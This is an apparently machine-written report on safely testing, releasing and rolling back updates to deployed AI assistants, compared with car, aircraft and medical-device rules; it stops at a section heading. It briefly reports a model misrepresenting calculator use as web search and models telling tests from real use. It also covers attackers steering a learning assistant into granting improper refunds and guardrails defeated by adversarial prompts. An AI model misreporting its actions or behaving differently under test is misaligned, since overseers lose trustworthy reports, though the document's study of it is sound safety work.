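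The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst was off by a factor of 21. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking" by GPT-5.4, in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2. The error arose mainly because the replay environment differed from the live one. For that model, assuming that rates would not change was about as accurate overall as using the replay. But the replay gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates did change.

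Models are also less likely to recognise replays as tests than traditional evaluations. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of items from traditional evaluations. Outsiders can use the method too, but less accurately. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when 100,000 public conversations replaced OpenAI's private ones. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

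### Starting with a few customers

The next stage is a canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial, time-limited deployment together with an evaluation. If a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises by one percentage point. This limits the harm to users but makes the fault hard to spot in the overall figures, so the operator has to track each version separately. Google also warns against comparing the service before and after a change. A courier strike in the same week could make a good update look bad, but if the old and new versions ran side by side, the strike would affect both.

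*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt for 24 to 48 hours. Suppose again that 1,000 of the shop's customers a week ask for $40 refunds they are not entitled to, and that a new version pays them all. A full release would cost the shop $40,000 in a week. If only 5% of customers got the new version for two days, the shop would pay about 14 improper refunds, or $570.

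Besides limiting traffic, the operator can restrict which tools the new version may use, how many calls it may make and what data it may read, as Lonkar suggests. Somebody must also have the authority to stop the release. The new version must not learn during the canary, because if it did, customers would be using a version that never passed the gate.

### How many conversations reveal a rare failure

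If a failure occurs independently in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For this to reach 95%,

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A failure that occurs in one of 10,000 conversations therefore takes about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Drug safety researchers use the same approximation in reverse, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If a side effect never appears in $n$ patients, its rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, the upper 95% confidence limit.

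The shop's 50,000 weekly conversations give these chances of seeing the one-in-10,000 failure:

| Release | Conversations | Chance of at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of customers for two days | 714 | 7% |
| 5% for a week | 2,500 | 22% |
| 25% for a week | 12,500 | 71% |
| Everyone for a week | 50,000 | 99% |

At 5% of traffic, reaching 30,000 conversations would take 12 weeks, and the shop would prepare 12 more updates in that time. Google strongly advises against running several canaries at once, because their effects can mix. So the shop has to update less often if it wants longer canaries. If it keeps updating weekly, it has to widen each release quickly or accept that everyone will be using the new version before a failure this rare appears.

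These figures also hold only if somebody recognises the failure. If the shop's monitoring catches only half of the cases, the shop needs about 60,000 conversations. Some failures are discovered much later, such as when a customer's kettle breaks and the warranty promise turns out to be false.

### Stopping a release automatically

Software can monitor a canary and withdraw it when a measure gets worse, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate is designed to be used once. If the software repeats it ten times as data accumulates, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix were repeating such tests to catch problems early.

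Lindon and colleagues instead use a sequential test, which keeps the total false alarm rate below a chosen limit however often the software checks the results. With this rule alone, the canary of a harmless update might never end, so they also stop the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter. Wang and colleagues used another form of sequential monitoring for LinkedIn's support agent, which let them end a planned four-week trial after two weeks.

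Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions because an average can hide serious harm to a few users. A new version of Netflix might leave the average wait for a film unchanged while making people with slow connections wait much longer. The shop doesn't need statistics for failures that should never happen, such as disclosing an address, because a single case can be enough to stop the release.

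Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows how long ordinary monitoring can take. In spring 2026, three changes made the company's coding agent worse for some users:

- A lower default for how much the model reasons, introduced on 4 March and reversed on 7 April.
- A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, introduced on 26 March and fixed on 10 April.
- An instruction to write shorter answers, introduced on 16 April and removed on 20 April.

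The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked at first like normal variation. The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Weeks of testing had shown no problem with the instruction about shorter answers, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable. None of the three changes altered the weights, so staging only weight updates would not have covered any of them.

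### Forecasting where a system's learning will lead

A canary release requires a fixed version to test, and a system that learns separately from each user, or after every conversation, may never have one. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how such systems change as they learn.

Evaluators would run the system through many long simulated histories in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They could script the conversations, use simulated customers who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own next steps. At regular intervals, they would pause learning and test the system. They would then use the results to train a monitor that takes the system's current state and some upcoming inputs and forecasts how its behaviour will change. Each forecast should include an estimate of its uncertainty.

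Circuit breakers would act on these forecasts after release. If the monitor predicts that the shop's assistant will grant 2–3% of improper refund requests next week and it grants 8%, the circuit breaker could pause learning or restore an earlier state. Pausing is quicker, but it leaves the assistant with whatever it has already learned.

Pacchiardi and colleagues raise two objections themselves. One is that tiny differences may grow, as they do in weather forecasting. If the difference between two copies of the assistant doubles with each weekly update, a 0.1% difference grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only about three weeks.

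The other is that a system may have several end states, which they call attractors. The simulated histories might all lead to an assistant that applies the refund policy. But if real customers reward generosity even once, the assistant may become more generous, earn more rewards and settle into giving everyone a refund. An attacker could deliberately push it into that state, and it might stay there after the attack ends.

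One pair of diverging histories shows sensitivity, and one history that ends badly shows that a bad end state is possible, but no number of good histories rules out either. If 1% of histories end badly, evaluators need to run 299 histories for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. If each history simulates a year of 2.6 million conversations, that is about 780 million conversations.

Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that nobody yet knows how common these problems are, and that testing today's memory systems would help find out. They also want developers to prefer designs that are easier to forecast, such as update rules under which small differences shrink. The proposal is still a research programme, and the one working forecaster they cite predicts how a model's behaviour changes within a conversation, not over months of use.

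### The NIST proof

According to a June 2026 announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a proof shows that no finite set of guardrails (the rules and filters that block forbidden requests) can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST cited the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument uses the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits", where $x$ is a prompt that the guardrails block. There are infinitely many blocked prompts but only finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits, so the statement is true for some blocked prompts. If a checker that accepts only true statements could verify one, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof, then output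 that $x$. Storing $n$ in the program takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits when $n$ is a million, so for large $n$ the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits. This contradicts what the checker verified, so the checker can never verify such a statement when $n$ is large.

This proves that some facts about blocked prompts are unprovable, but those facts concern how short a program can produce the prompt, not whether the prompt gets past a filter. Every prompt in the argument is, by definition, one that the guardrails block. The theorem would apply even to a filter that stopped every attack by rejecting all requests. The proof therefore doesn't establish that every set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it. Vassilev also cites better evidence for that claim, a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

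The proof also doesn't give a rate of successful attacks or show that updating works. Vassilev writes only that adding rules against newly discovered prompts "may be effective". NIST's advice is still sensible: search for attacks before others find them, update the guardrails, and prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. But the proof is not about learning after deployment, and each new guardrail is itself a change that needs testing.

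Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a limit that bears more directly on monitoring. In the paper's setup, a gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Watching a program run will eventually reveal any forbidden action it takes, but no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do something forbidden only if it finds one. Showing that this program is safe would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which remains open.

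Gatekeeping can still work despite that result, which concerns the worst case. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that such obstacles are not typical. A gatekeeper can also refuse whatever it can't verify, as long as it can still approve the programs it needs. For example, the shop could let its assistant pay refunds only through a tool that checks the order date, without having to predict everything the assistant might say.

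### What a rollback needs

Restoring the old weights is rarely enough to undo an update. Lonkar's list for a full recovery includes the earlier configuration, the versions of tools and interfaces, the settings that route requests, and a snapshot of the memory if the update changed it. Removing an adapter can restore the earlier weights exactly, but the assistant may still behave differently if its memory has changed since the adapter was added.

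The parts also have to work together. If the week 14 update changes how the assistant stores return periods, from "60 days" to an expiry date for each order, the week 13 version may not be able to read the new entries. The shop would then have to convert them back or restore the old snapshot, which would lose everything customers have told the assistant since it was taken.

Operators should rehearse rollbacks so that they discover problems such as missing files before an emergency. Even OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. The shop could restore an old version on a test server each month, run its standard prompts and compare the answers with those on record.

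### What a rollback leaves behind

Going back to an earlier version changes what the assistant will do next, but not what it has already done.

| What remains | Example at the shop | What the shop can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions already taken | Improper refunds and a disclosed address | Cancel refunds that are still pending; nobody can recall the address |
| Notes written elsewhere | A false warranty promise in a customer's order record | Search for entries that the bad version wrote |
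| Data the bad version generated | Its conversations in next week's training batch | Exclude them by version number |
| Users' reliance | A customer throws away a receipt on the assistant's advice | Contact the customer and honour the advice |

Good records make most of these repairs possible. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes support agents at the digital bank Nubank that log the inputs and outputs of every tool call. With such a log, the shop could list every refund it needed to review. Nubank also makes actions safe to repeat, since a model may retry after an unclear error. Without that protection, a repair that runs twice could charge a customer twice.

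The generated data is the easiest to overlook. Training on week 14's conversations can give the restored assistant the same fault again, even if the shop removes the conversations with visible mistakes. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before release and controlling them more strictly, for instance by requiring a person's approval.

### Removing one lesson and keeping the rest

A rollback also discards good lessons. Suppose the shop discovers in week 30 that the week 22 update taught the assistant to skip receipt checks. Restoring the week 21 version removes the fault, but it also removes eight later updates. Machine unlearning is meant to remove only the unwanted lesson.

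If training on data $D$ produces the model $A(D)$, exact unlearning of a subset $S$ must produce a model that follows the same probability distribution as $A(D \setminus S)$, a model trained without $S$. Retraining from an earlier version without the bad data achieves this, and splitting the data among separate adapters reduces the amount of retraining. But the shop must still have the remaining data, and $S$ may have to include the conversations from weeks 23 to 30, when the assistant was already skipping receipt checks.

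Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining because it adjusts the current weights, for example by training the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. It may also damage related knowledge, so that the assistant starts requiring receipts from everyone, or hide a lesson without removing it. Researchers have often found that a little further training restores supposedly forgotten material, which is a particular problem for an assistant that trains every week.

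A rollback is easier to verify than approximate unlearning, because the shop can compare the restored files with their recorded hashes. Approximate unlearning produces a new version of the model, and only tests can show what it has kept or lost. The shop could therefore restore week 21 at once to protect customers, then retrain on the later lessons it trusts and put the result through the gate and a canary like any other update.

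## What vehicle and aircraft regulators require for software changes

The shop can release or undo an update whenever it likes, because nobody outside has to approve its assistant. Aircraft makers, and carmakers in much of the world, need an authority's approval before they can sell a product. When they change the software, they have to show that the approval still holds. Most of these rules were not written for AI, but they deal with the same problem, that the product in use is no longer quite the one somebody tested.

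### One update under UN Regulation No. 156

The EU, Japan, South Korea and other parties to a 1958 UN agreement use type approval for cars. An authority tests a sample of a model and approves every car built to the same design. Separate regulations cover steering, braking and other systems, and UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) covers the carmaker's later changes to the software.

The carmaker first needs a software update management system, a set of documented procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An authority assesses these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority can recheck the procedures at any time and withdraw the certificate. Before approving a model, it also tests a vehicle to confirm that the company does what its documents describe.

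The regulation links software to approvals through an identifier called an RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of another UN regulation. UNECE's *UN R156* gives the example of RX79SWIN for steering software, which falls under Regulation No. 79. The carmaker keeps a register of the software versions each identifier covers, along with their checksums. An inspector can plug into the car's diagnostic port, read the identifier and look it up.

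Suppose a carmaker wants its steering assistance to keep cars closer to the middle of the lane, and plans to send the change wirelessly, or "over the air".

1. Engineers identify the other systems that depend on the steering software. They choose which cars should get the update and check that it is compatible with each car's last known hardware and software.
2. They assess whether the update alters anything the steering approval relied on, adds or changes a function, or affects another system needed for safe driving. They also have to consider whether the old test results still cover the car.
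3. If the update affects the approval, the company notifies the authority, which can accept that the car still complies or demand a further test report. If this leads to an extended or new approval, the RXSWIN changes. If the engineers find no effect on any approval, the company can go ahead without asking.
4. The company records the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. It also records the configuration before and after.
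5. The driver can see what the update will change before it installs. The car must have enough power to finish the installation and to recover from a failure. If installing on the move could be unsafe, the company has to make sure that nobody can drive the car meanwhile.
6. If the installation fails or stops halfway, the car restores the previous version or enters a safe state.

In step 2, the engineers use fixed reference points for the comparison, namely the functions the car had when its type was approved and when it was registered. This guards against the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues simulated, although each extension of the approval moves the reference.

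An unchanged RXSWIN means that no software change since the last approval was judged important enough to need another one. The software may still have changed, so an investigator also needs the checksums in the register, which identify the exact version.

The recovery rule in step 6 is also narrower than the rollback the shop needs, because it covers only updates that fail to install. If an update installs correctly but makes the car steer badly, the regulation leaves the problem to the carmaker's procedures and to the authorities that handle recalls.

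Step 2 is probably the weakest point, because the carmaker decides whether its own update needs outside review. If the engineers wrongly conclude that the update has no effect, the authority may learn of the mistake only from a later audit or an accident.

Splitting oversight between authorities can make such mistakes harder to catch. In March 2026, Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a company's procedures and another had approved its vehicles, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Germany proposed that the same authority do both. The UK objected that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that deal with several authorities, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

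A revised version of UN Regulation No. 156 became binding on 4 June 2026 (*Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026). A proposal from May would let a carmaker hold separate approvals for the software in cars already on the road and in new ones. Without this change, a single approval has to describe both groups, which may be running different versions.

### Self-certification and recall in the United States

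The United States has no type approval for cars, so manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. They don't need permission for ordinary software updates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test the vehicles and investigate afterwards. A company that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and fix it for free.

In October 2020, Tesla released a version of its Full Self-Driving Beta software with a "rolling stop" feature, which could take a car through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the junction seemed clear. State traffic laws require a full stop. After NHTSA raised the matter in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and switched the feature off with a wireless update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

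The cars were doing what the update programmed them to do, so nothing had malfunctioned. Regulation No. 156 would have required Tesla to assess the new function before releasing it. In the United States, cars behaved this way on public roads for 15 months before the recall.

A software recall can be quick to deliver and still be inadequate. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add warnings and controls to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. Four months later, NHTSA opened an investigation of the remedy after crashes involving cars that had received it. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

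### The 2026 rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved two versions of the first global rules for self-driving vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it under the 1958 agreement, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

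Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. A UN notification (2026) dated 30 July gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both texts rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, monitor its vehicles in service and report significant safety events. An authority reviews the safety case and audits the manufacturer's test scenarios to check that they cover the conditions that vehicles can reasonably be expected to meet.

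In-service monitoring could reveal that an update has made a driving system worse. It is less settled how large a change must be to require another outside review. "System updates and thresholds" was on a list of future work when the responsible group met in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance that followed in November covers the safety case and monitoring after deployment.

Regulators have been more direct about AI that learns on the road. In 2023, two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, presented their *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) to the UN working party on automated vehicles. According to the minutes published alongside it, the French expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union went further and advised the group to consider a general ban on online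 learning, in which a system keeps training while in use. The industry representative named poisoned data as a major issue.

No ban followed, but UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that AI updates not significantly modify certified functions unless the manufacturer resumes certification. This is guidance, and which updates it covers depends largely on how "significantly" is interpreted.

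Some governments now want fewer approvals for each model. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, under which authorities would check how a company handles data, training, testing and changes. One aim, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, is to avoid re-approving model updates. The same month, Japan raised concerns about "end-to-end" driving systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Investigators may struggle to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. Those difficulties make it harder to judge what a new version has changed, so the Dutch approach would rely heavily on the company's own tests.

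The United States had no binding federal rule for automated driving as of May 2026. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft template in January, and in July it began updating its voluntary guidance. The comment period runs until July 2027.

### Minor and major changes to aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve each aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Later changes to the design also need approval.

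US regulation 14 CFR 21.93 classifies aircraft design changes as minor or major. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A company can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, without first submitting its data. For a major change, it must submit evidence that the aircraft still complies.

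A second rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which edition of the safety standards a changed aircraft must meet. By default, it is the edition in force when the company applies for the change. But the company may use older standards if the FAA finds the change not significant, for parts of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the new standard would be impractical or add little safety.

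A change is automatically significant if it alters the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with all earlier relevant ones. As written, this rule prevents a company from dividing one large change into many small ones.

### Checking changed software under DO-178C

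For aircraft software, most manufacturers follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that the FAA and EASA accept as a way to show compliance. It sorts software by the worst consequence of a failure. Developers must meet 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 26 for Level D software, whose failure would have minor consequences at worst. Level E software can't affect safety and has no objectives.

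DO-178C depends on tracing each requirement for the aircraft system to software requirements, then to more detailed ones, then to lines of code and tests. Engineers can follow these links in both directions to find the code that implements a requirement or the reason a line of code exists.

At Level A, tests must also show that every condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. Suppose the software sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up. Three tests are enough:

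| Below 500 feet | Gear up | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

The first two rows differ only in height, and the first and third differ only in the gear. A decision with $n$ independent conditions needs at least $n + 1$ such tests, whereas trying every combination would take $2^n$.

When developers change approved software, they start with a change-impact analysis. If the 500-foot limit becomes 400, engineers trace that requirement to its code and tests. They also check what data the code passes on, which functions call it and whether its timing has changed. They then verify the changed parts again, along with everything the change could affect, and keep the earlier results for the rest. This saves a great deal of work, but it is safe only if the engineers find everything the change affects.

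### How the 737 MAX changes were judged too narrowly

Boeing applied in 2012 to add the 737 MAX to a type certificate that dated from 1967, and the FAA approved it in 2017. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

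In the first design, MCAS acted only when sensors measured both a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it no longer required a high g-force and could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. One faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected the tail's movement.

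Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests moved the tail but didn't reproduce a sensor failure, which would also have set off several confusing alarms. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA test pilots knew about the 2016 change, but key engineers responsible for judging the risk said they didn't.

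Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software to compare both sensors, act only once per event and let pilots overcome it.

The software did what its requirements specified, so it had no bug in the usual sense. Checking code against requirements, as DO-178C requires, can't reveal that a requirement is dangerous. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed aircraft, but that the process didn't adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human factors. The rule let them concentrate on the changed parts without analysing every interaction across the whole aircraft.

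The shop could make the same mistake with far less at stake. Suppose it approves an update that lets the assistant issue refunds of up to $20 when a customer's photo shows damage. Later it raises the limit to $100 and stops requiring a photo. A reviewer who treats the second change as an adjustment to an approved feature may keep the original risk rating, even though a customer can now get five times as much money with one false statement.

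### Aviation's position on models that learn

Aviation regulators have so far planned for models that stop learning before approval. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed when it enters service, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation. The agency wants to start with learned systems in lower-risk uses, because developers can test a fixed version much as they test other software.

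EASA's concept paper of March 2024 likewise covers models trained offline and frozen at the time of approval, and excludes those that adapt in service. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which build on that work.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint process for certifying machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in mid-2025. The committee limited the first issue to models that developers train offline on labelled examples and freeze before use. Later issues may cover reinforcement learning and learning in service.

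None of these documents bans learning in flight, but they give manufacturers no agreed way to show that a system that does so is safe. For a passenger aircraft, this has much the same effect as a ban. Manufacturers can still retrain a frozen model on the ground and submit it as a new version, so the system can learn from experience, but only as fast as new versions are approved.

Adaptive systems have flown as experiments. In the 2000s, NASA tested a modified F-15 whose neural network adjusted the controls in flight to compensate for simulated damage. Run-time assurance, described in the ASTM standard F3269, is more promising for operational use. A simple, conventionally verified monitor checks a complex function and switches to a safe backup if the function is about to leave its permitted range. The complex function can then be hard to predict, as long as the monitor catches every dangerous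 output and the backup works.

### What would carry over to a weekly update

The shop could use the regulators' method of identifying versions almost unchanged. Type approval also uses a separate identifier for each protected function, which the shop's log lacks. The shop could have identifiers for refunds, privacy and warranty advice, and change each one only when a review finds that an update affects that function. A customer or regulator could then check the refund identifier to see whether last month's review of refunds still applies.

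Impact analysis also carries over, but the method has to change. An engineer can trace the 500-foot limit to a few lines of code. A weight in the assistant's network has no specific role, so an engineer can't trace it to a requirement or safely leave any part of the model out of the retest.

Full code coverage also shows very little about how a neural network behaves, because the program that runs it is mostly a short routine that multiplies and adds numbers. A few inputs can exercise every line, and the same lines run whether the model refuses a dangerous request or complies.

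DO-178C lets developers verify a parameter file separately from the program that uses it, but they must first show that the program works with any values the file's specification allows. For a neural network, that would mean verifying every model whose weights fall within a permitted range. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues could do this only for small networks or parts of larger ones.

For weight updates, the shop has to replace tracing with behavioural tests and rerun all of them for each update. This is less of a burden than it would be for an aircraft because software can run most of the tests overnight. But the results are weaker, since they cover only the behaviour that the tests bring out. Tracing works much better for a text memory such as ESCROW's, where a reviewer can follow the links from a changed policy clause to the skills it affects.

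The parts of the system that aren't learned can meet the older standard in full. For instance, the refund tool that checks order dates is ordinary code, so engineers can trace and test every branch of it. The shop could keep its most important limits in code like this and let the assistant learn within them.

Independent approval is the hardest requirement to fit into a weekly schedule. The periods in the table cover different things, and those for the MAX include far more than software, but they show how much the timescales differ.

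| Process | Duration | Weekly updates in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 737 MAX, from application to approval | About 5 years | About 260 |
| 737 MAX, from grounding to clearance | 20 months | 88 |
| Tesla's rolling stops, from release to recall | 15 months | 66 |
| One certificate for update procedures under Regulation No. 156 | Up to 3 years | 156 |

Even an authority that took only six weeks per update would always have six updates waiting, and the assistant would be answering customers with a version built from conversations six weeks old. If the shop released updates without waiting, the authority would be judging versions that customers no longer used.

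The certificate is the only item in the table designed to cover many updates. Under a similar scheme, an outside body would approve the shop's procedures, and the shop would ask for individual approval only when an update affected a protected function. Most weekly updates could go ahead with a record and no delay. (Medical regulators have gone a step further by approving specific future changes in advance.)

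But this brings back the weakness in step 2, and the MAX is a warning against leaving the classification entirely to the company. An auditor could recheck a random sample of the updates that the shop had classed as harmless. Suppose ten of the year's 52 are wrongly classed and the auditor rechecks five. The chance of finding at least one mistake is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{42}{5}}{\binom{52}{5}} \approx 67\%.$$

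If only one is wrong, the chance is just under 10%. Random audits are therefore good at exposing a careless company but will probably miss a single bad update. The auditor would be more likely to catch it by testing each quarter's version against the originally approved version, across all the protected functions at once. This would also detect the cumulative effects that the panel found missing from the MAX review.

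## Approving a plan of future changes in advance in medicine and EU law

In the United States, a medical device maker can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan, called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), lists the changes and the methods for making them. If the company later makes a listed change using the approved methods, it doesn't have to apply again.

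Congress authorised these plans in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In August 2025, FDA issued its current guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which follows its 2024 guidance of the same title. The guidance isn't binding, but companies must carry out updates exactly as an authorised plan prescribes, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. If they don't, FDA can seize the devices or seek a court order.

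### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists what the company intends to change. The company might retrain the model on new data to make it more accurate, support another make of camera, or improve results for a group of patients who were rare in the original data. FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the company can test. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

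The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will make each change. It covers four subjects:

- Data: how the company will collect and label new examples, and how it will keep the test data away from the developers.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what starts a round of retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
- Performance tests: the measures, statistical methods and pass marks. If an update fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the update.
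- Update procedure: how the new version reaches users, what the company tells them, and how it monitors the device afterwards.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change relative to the unmodified device. It must also cover how the changes affect each other and what their combined effect is.

Much of this guidance matches the gate that the shop needs. FDA wants companies to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against bio-creep. It also asks how a company that reuses test data will keep its developers from learning too much about that data. The guidance is weaker on rollback, where it only includes a question about whether the company has criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

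Another rule limits drift from one product to the next. Most AI devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version from before those changes. The maker can use the changed version for comparison only after FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

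### Automatic and local changes

A plan must state whether people or software will implement each change. FDA will consider automatic changes, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that companies set "boundaries or guardrails" for them. Updates can happen once a year or less often, or continuously as the device adapts to new data, so FDA could in principle authorise a device that learns on its own.

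The plan must also state whether a change will be the same on every device or will differ between hospitals or patients. The company has to explain which local conditions justify local changes, and the labelling should describe each site's version. If 200 hospitals each receive four local updates a year, the company has 800 updates to test each year, and each hospital may have few patients to test its own on.

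### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart activity and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the company to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided the retrained model's sensitivity stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

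FDA does not specify the figures. Suppose the original version detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. A retrained version gives significantly fewer false alarms and detects 89.5% of emergencies, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in detection is −1.4 to +0.4 points. The largest plausible loss is within the margin, so the company can update the labelling, inform users and release the new version without applying to FDA. If a smaller test had found the same half-point loss with an interval of −2.6 to +1.6 points, the new version would not have qualified, because the largest plausible loss would have exceeded the margin.

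In the FDA's second scenario, retraining leaves false alarms and sensitivity unchanged, but the company notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The company wants to add prediction to the device's stated uses. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the company needs a new authorisation.

A change listed in a plan can also fall outside it if the company doesn't follow the plan's protocol. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different method from the protocol's for deciding which answers are correct, so it must apply again.

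Retraining gave the monitor a new ability that nobody had planned. The FDA can deal with this because the company must apply before marketing the ability, and because the monitor only sounds an alarm. A general-purpose assistant, however, could start using a new ability with customers before its developer knew about it.

### How many devices have a plan

Few companies use the plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). FDA recommends that public summaries describe a plan, but only 72% of the plans had a public description covering the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates.

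*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) found a higher rate for 2024 alone, with plans in 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. Both studies found that most devices had no plan, but their figures are hard to reconcile. If both were right about the number of plans, 2023 and 2025 together would have produced only 15. They also seem to have counted devices differently, since the other study's 794 devices in three years average 265 a year, compared with 168 for 2024 here.

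There seems to be no published count of authorised devices that learn automatically. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, report more than 1,500 authorised machine-learning devices in June 2026 and describe those on the market as generally locked. So FDA's willingness to consider automatic learning has had little visible effect.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease, is an example of how a company can use a plan approved in advance to make an ordinary update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated device had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the company had to check that the new version was not inferior to the previous one for particular groups of patients.

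### Turning a plan into decisions

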